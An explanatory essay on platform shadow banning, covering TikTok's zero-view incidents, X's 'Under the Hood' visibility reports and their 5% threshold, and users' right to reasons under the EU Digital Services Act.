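Conservative groups in the United States have compiled similar lists. In NewsBusters' *The Secondhand Censorship Effect*, the Media Research Center, a conservative advocacy organization, counted 172 cases of "direct censorship" in the first quarter of 2022 and more than 4,000 in its full database. The list covers much more than shadow bans, including Twitter's and Facebook's suspensions of Donald Trump. Like the Human Rights Watch collection, it doesn't show how many comparable posts from each side the platforms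 left alone.

The 2018 complaints about Twitter's search suggestions were easier to verify, because anyone could type the Republicans' names into the search box and see that they were missing from the suggestions. This showed that the accounts had lost visibility, but not that Twitter had a political motive. Leibniz-HBI notes that since Musk bought the company, people have also accused it of limiting accounts that disagree with him. People seem to suspect the platform of limiting whichever side they think its owner opposes.

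### TikTok's zero views

TikTok has twice faced accusations of shadow banning over view counts that showed zero. During the George Floyd protests in 2020, the hashtags #BlackLivesMatter and #GeorgeFloyd appeared to have no views. TikTok apologized, blamed a display fault, and said that videos tagged #BlackLivesMatter had drawn more than two billion views.

In January 2026, days after a new joint venture whose main investors included Oracle took over TikTok's American business, users found that videos wouldn't upload or had no views. Some accused the new owners of suppressing criticism of immigration enforcement and President Trump, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, announced a review. TikTok blamed a power failure at an American data centre and said the zero view counts were a display error caused by slow server responses. It later said that winter weather had knocked out a site run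 by Oracle and affected tens of thousands of servers.

A failure on that scale would explain why uploads and counters broke for videos on every subject. Many people were posting about a fatal shooting by federal immigration officers in Minneapolis that weekend, so they would have seen the fault on those videos. But TikTok could also have demoted political videos during the outage. It could test this by comparing how often political and non-political uploads failed in the same hours. Ibrahim and Girmay's audit can't show whether demotion occurred, because they collected their data in April and had too few videos about immigration enforcement.

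### How suspicion changes what people post

Users who think a platform is penalizing them often change what they write. Ibrahim and Girmay cite several studies in which TikTok creators concluded that the app suppressed posts about marginalized identities or unpopular politics, then changed their posts to test the penalty or get around it. Users have also coined words such as "unalive" for "kill" and "seggs" for "sex" to avoid filters that may not exist.

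Such beliefs can survive because users never run the experiment that would disprove them. Suppose a creator's videos average 1,000 views but vary widely. A video about a protest gets 400, so she switches to cooking, and the next one gets 1,000. She concludes that the app punishes politics. Another video about the protest might also have got 1,000, since an unusually bad result tends to be followed by a more typical one, but she doesn't find out because she has stopped making them.

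The stakes are higher for people who earn a living from their posts. In the Daily Dot's *Report says shadowbanning is real—and it's suppressing sex workers*, a sex worker describes a fall in engagement since June and suspects Twitter has become less likely to show her posts to followers. The article covers a survey by Hacking//Hustling, a collective of sex workers and technologists, that compared the experiences of sex workers and activists. The respondents reported their own experiences, so the survey is better evidence of what they feared and how they coped than of what Twitter did.

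These changes happen whether or not the suspicion is correct. If people stop expressing an opinion because they expect a penalty, the public sees less of that opinion, but an audit of how the platform treats the remaining posts would find nothing wrong. The interviews don't show how much speech disappears this way. To measure it, researchers would have to compare people who differ only in what they believe about the platform.

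### What Instagram and X now tell their users

Instagram's Account Status page originally showed users which of their posts the company had removed. Since December 2022, businesses and creators with professional accounts have also been able to check there whether something they posted makes their account ineligible for recommendation to people who don't follow it. They can edit or delete the post, or ask for a review. Users can't confirm such a restriction from view counts, but the page only covers restrictions for breaking Instagram's recommendation rules.

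In September 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that X was also notifying accounts it had labelled as potentially sensitive. X warned that it might exclude them from search, trends and both main timelines. It offered an appeal, but it was unclear how that would work.

Under the Hood, which X began testing in August 2026, goes further because it covers many kinds of visibility label. According to Social Media Today, X first offered it only to a random group of accounts that were at least a year old and had posted at least ten times in the previous month. Their owners got a data file that gave monthly totals but didn't list the posts concerned. Begeek's *Les shadowbans de X deviennent plus visibles, sans vraiment devenir plus clairs* (2026) describes an example in which two posts had labels for sexual content that hid them from minors and from people who didn't follow the account. The file also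 arrives late. Roboin Blog found that X had generated the one for July on 8 August.

In September X also began showing users the restrictions it imposes to comply with local law, including the country concerned, according to Social Media Today's *X shares more insight into penalties impacting post reach* (2026). This lets users distinguish a government's demand from X's own decision, which Begeek's *Le shadowban devient un peu moins mystérieux sur X* (2026) describes as the main purpose of the change.

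Since 30 October the tool has also listed the individual posts that received a label, but only if fewer than 5% of the account's posts in the reporting period received that label. According to Pop Culture News' *X now lets users see which posts were shadowbanned* (2026), the tool is open to free and paid users who meet the original age and posting requirements.

The 5% threshold prevents people who post only occasionally from finding out which of their posts X labelled. An account with 10 to 20 posts a month qualifies for a report, but a single labelled post is at least 5% of its total. The developer behind Roboin Blog, who posted 383 times in July, could have had 19 posts with the same label and still seen them all listed. Someone who writes mostly about a subject that X's filters often flag would easily exceed 5%, and so would not see which posts were labelled either.

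### The right to reasons in the European Union

In the EU, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to give users a clear and specific statement of reasons when they restrict a user's post because it is illegal or breaks their terms. Platforms must explain what the restriction is, which facts and rule it is based on, whether software made the decision and how to challenge it. Clayton Bax points out in Onyx Digital Intelligence's analysis of X's code that recital 55 of the act expressly includes demotion in ranking and shadow banning among these restrictions.

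In October 2023, X restricted the account of Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, after he criticized the European Commission's campaign for a law on child sexual abuse material, and other people had trouble finding him in search. In July 2024, the Amsterdam District Court ruled that X had broken its contract with him, had failed to give him the specific reasons that Article 17 requires, and had not given him an effective way to contact the company. In a separate case, the court ordered X under data-protection law to give him information about its automated decisions.

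Mekić learned of the restriction because other people noticed it, and he had the expertise to go to court. The right is much less useful to someone who never receives a statement and so doesn't know there is anything to challenge. Bax notes that a South African user with the same label on the same reply would have no equivalent right, and neither would an American.

Article 17 is also limited to restrictions that a platform imposes because content is illegal or breaches its terms. If a post ranks low only because a model predicts that viewers won't like it, the platform has a good argument that it has imposed no restriction. The act's separate rule on recommendations requires platforms to explain only the main criteria, so it doesn't entitle an author to know why a particular post ranked low.

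### What an empty report leaves out

Under the Hood cannot disclose a low score from the ranking model, because such a score has no label. An empty report is still evidence against demotion. Suppose the tool would reveal half of the demotions in the invented example, and that no other account had a label. Among the accounts whose views halved, 9 that were demoted and all 147 that were not would get an empty report. For a user with an empty report, the chance of demotion would fall from 11% to about 6%.

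A label doesn't prove that the platform caused a fall in views either. The developer's July report shows that X labelled two of the account's 383 posts. Those two would have needed to be exceptionally popular for their loss to halve the account's views. The report gives the number of posts affected but doesn't include an estimate of how many people would otherwise have seen them.

The distinction between labels and scores is also changing. Mick reports that in November 2026 X added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. According to the code, X doesn't count predicted replies when it ranks a post labelled for soliciting them. He couldn't confirm that this was already in effect, because one switch isn't public. Under the August weights, a post with a 2% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply would lose five-sixths of its positive score. But X could at least show the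 author the label.

X's Keith Coleman suggests that users give a language model the published code and their own account data and ask what affects their posts. The model could explain the rules, but it couldn't tell a user what score a particular post received in a particular viewer's feed, because neither the code nor the account data contains that score. If the model guessed, a plausible answer might add to the folklore.

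### The case for keeping some of it secret

Companies say that full disclosure would help spammers, and this is partly true. A spammer who sends 100 versions of an advertisement and learns that X has labelled 60 of them can drop those and send more of the other 40. If nobody tells her, she wastes effort on messages that hardly anyone sees. Hojati and Nault, in *Content Moderation with Shadowbanning*, list preventing this kind of reverse engineering among the benefits for a platform, along with slowing the spread of harmful posts. But they also list fewer appeals and not needing an explicit policy, which users have good reason to object to.

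The 5% threshold makes some sense as a defence against spam. The spammer in this example would get no list, because X labelled 60% of her posts. She could get round the rule by hiding four test messages among 96 harmless posts, but might have to wait more than a month for the result. She could also learn much the same sooner by using other accounts to look for her messages, which is easier for someone who runs hundreds of accounts than for an ordinary user.

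Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act doesn't require a statement of reasons for restricting "deceptive high-volume commercial content", so a platform can demote such content without telling the advertiser why. Political posts have no similar exemption. In Onyx Digital Intelligence's reading, the act doesn't oblige X to publish the instructions it gives its spam classifier. A platform can therefore tell a user that it has restricted a post, and under which rule, without revealing the details of its detection system.
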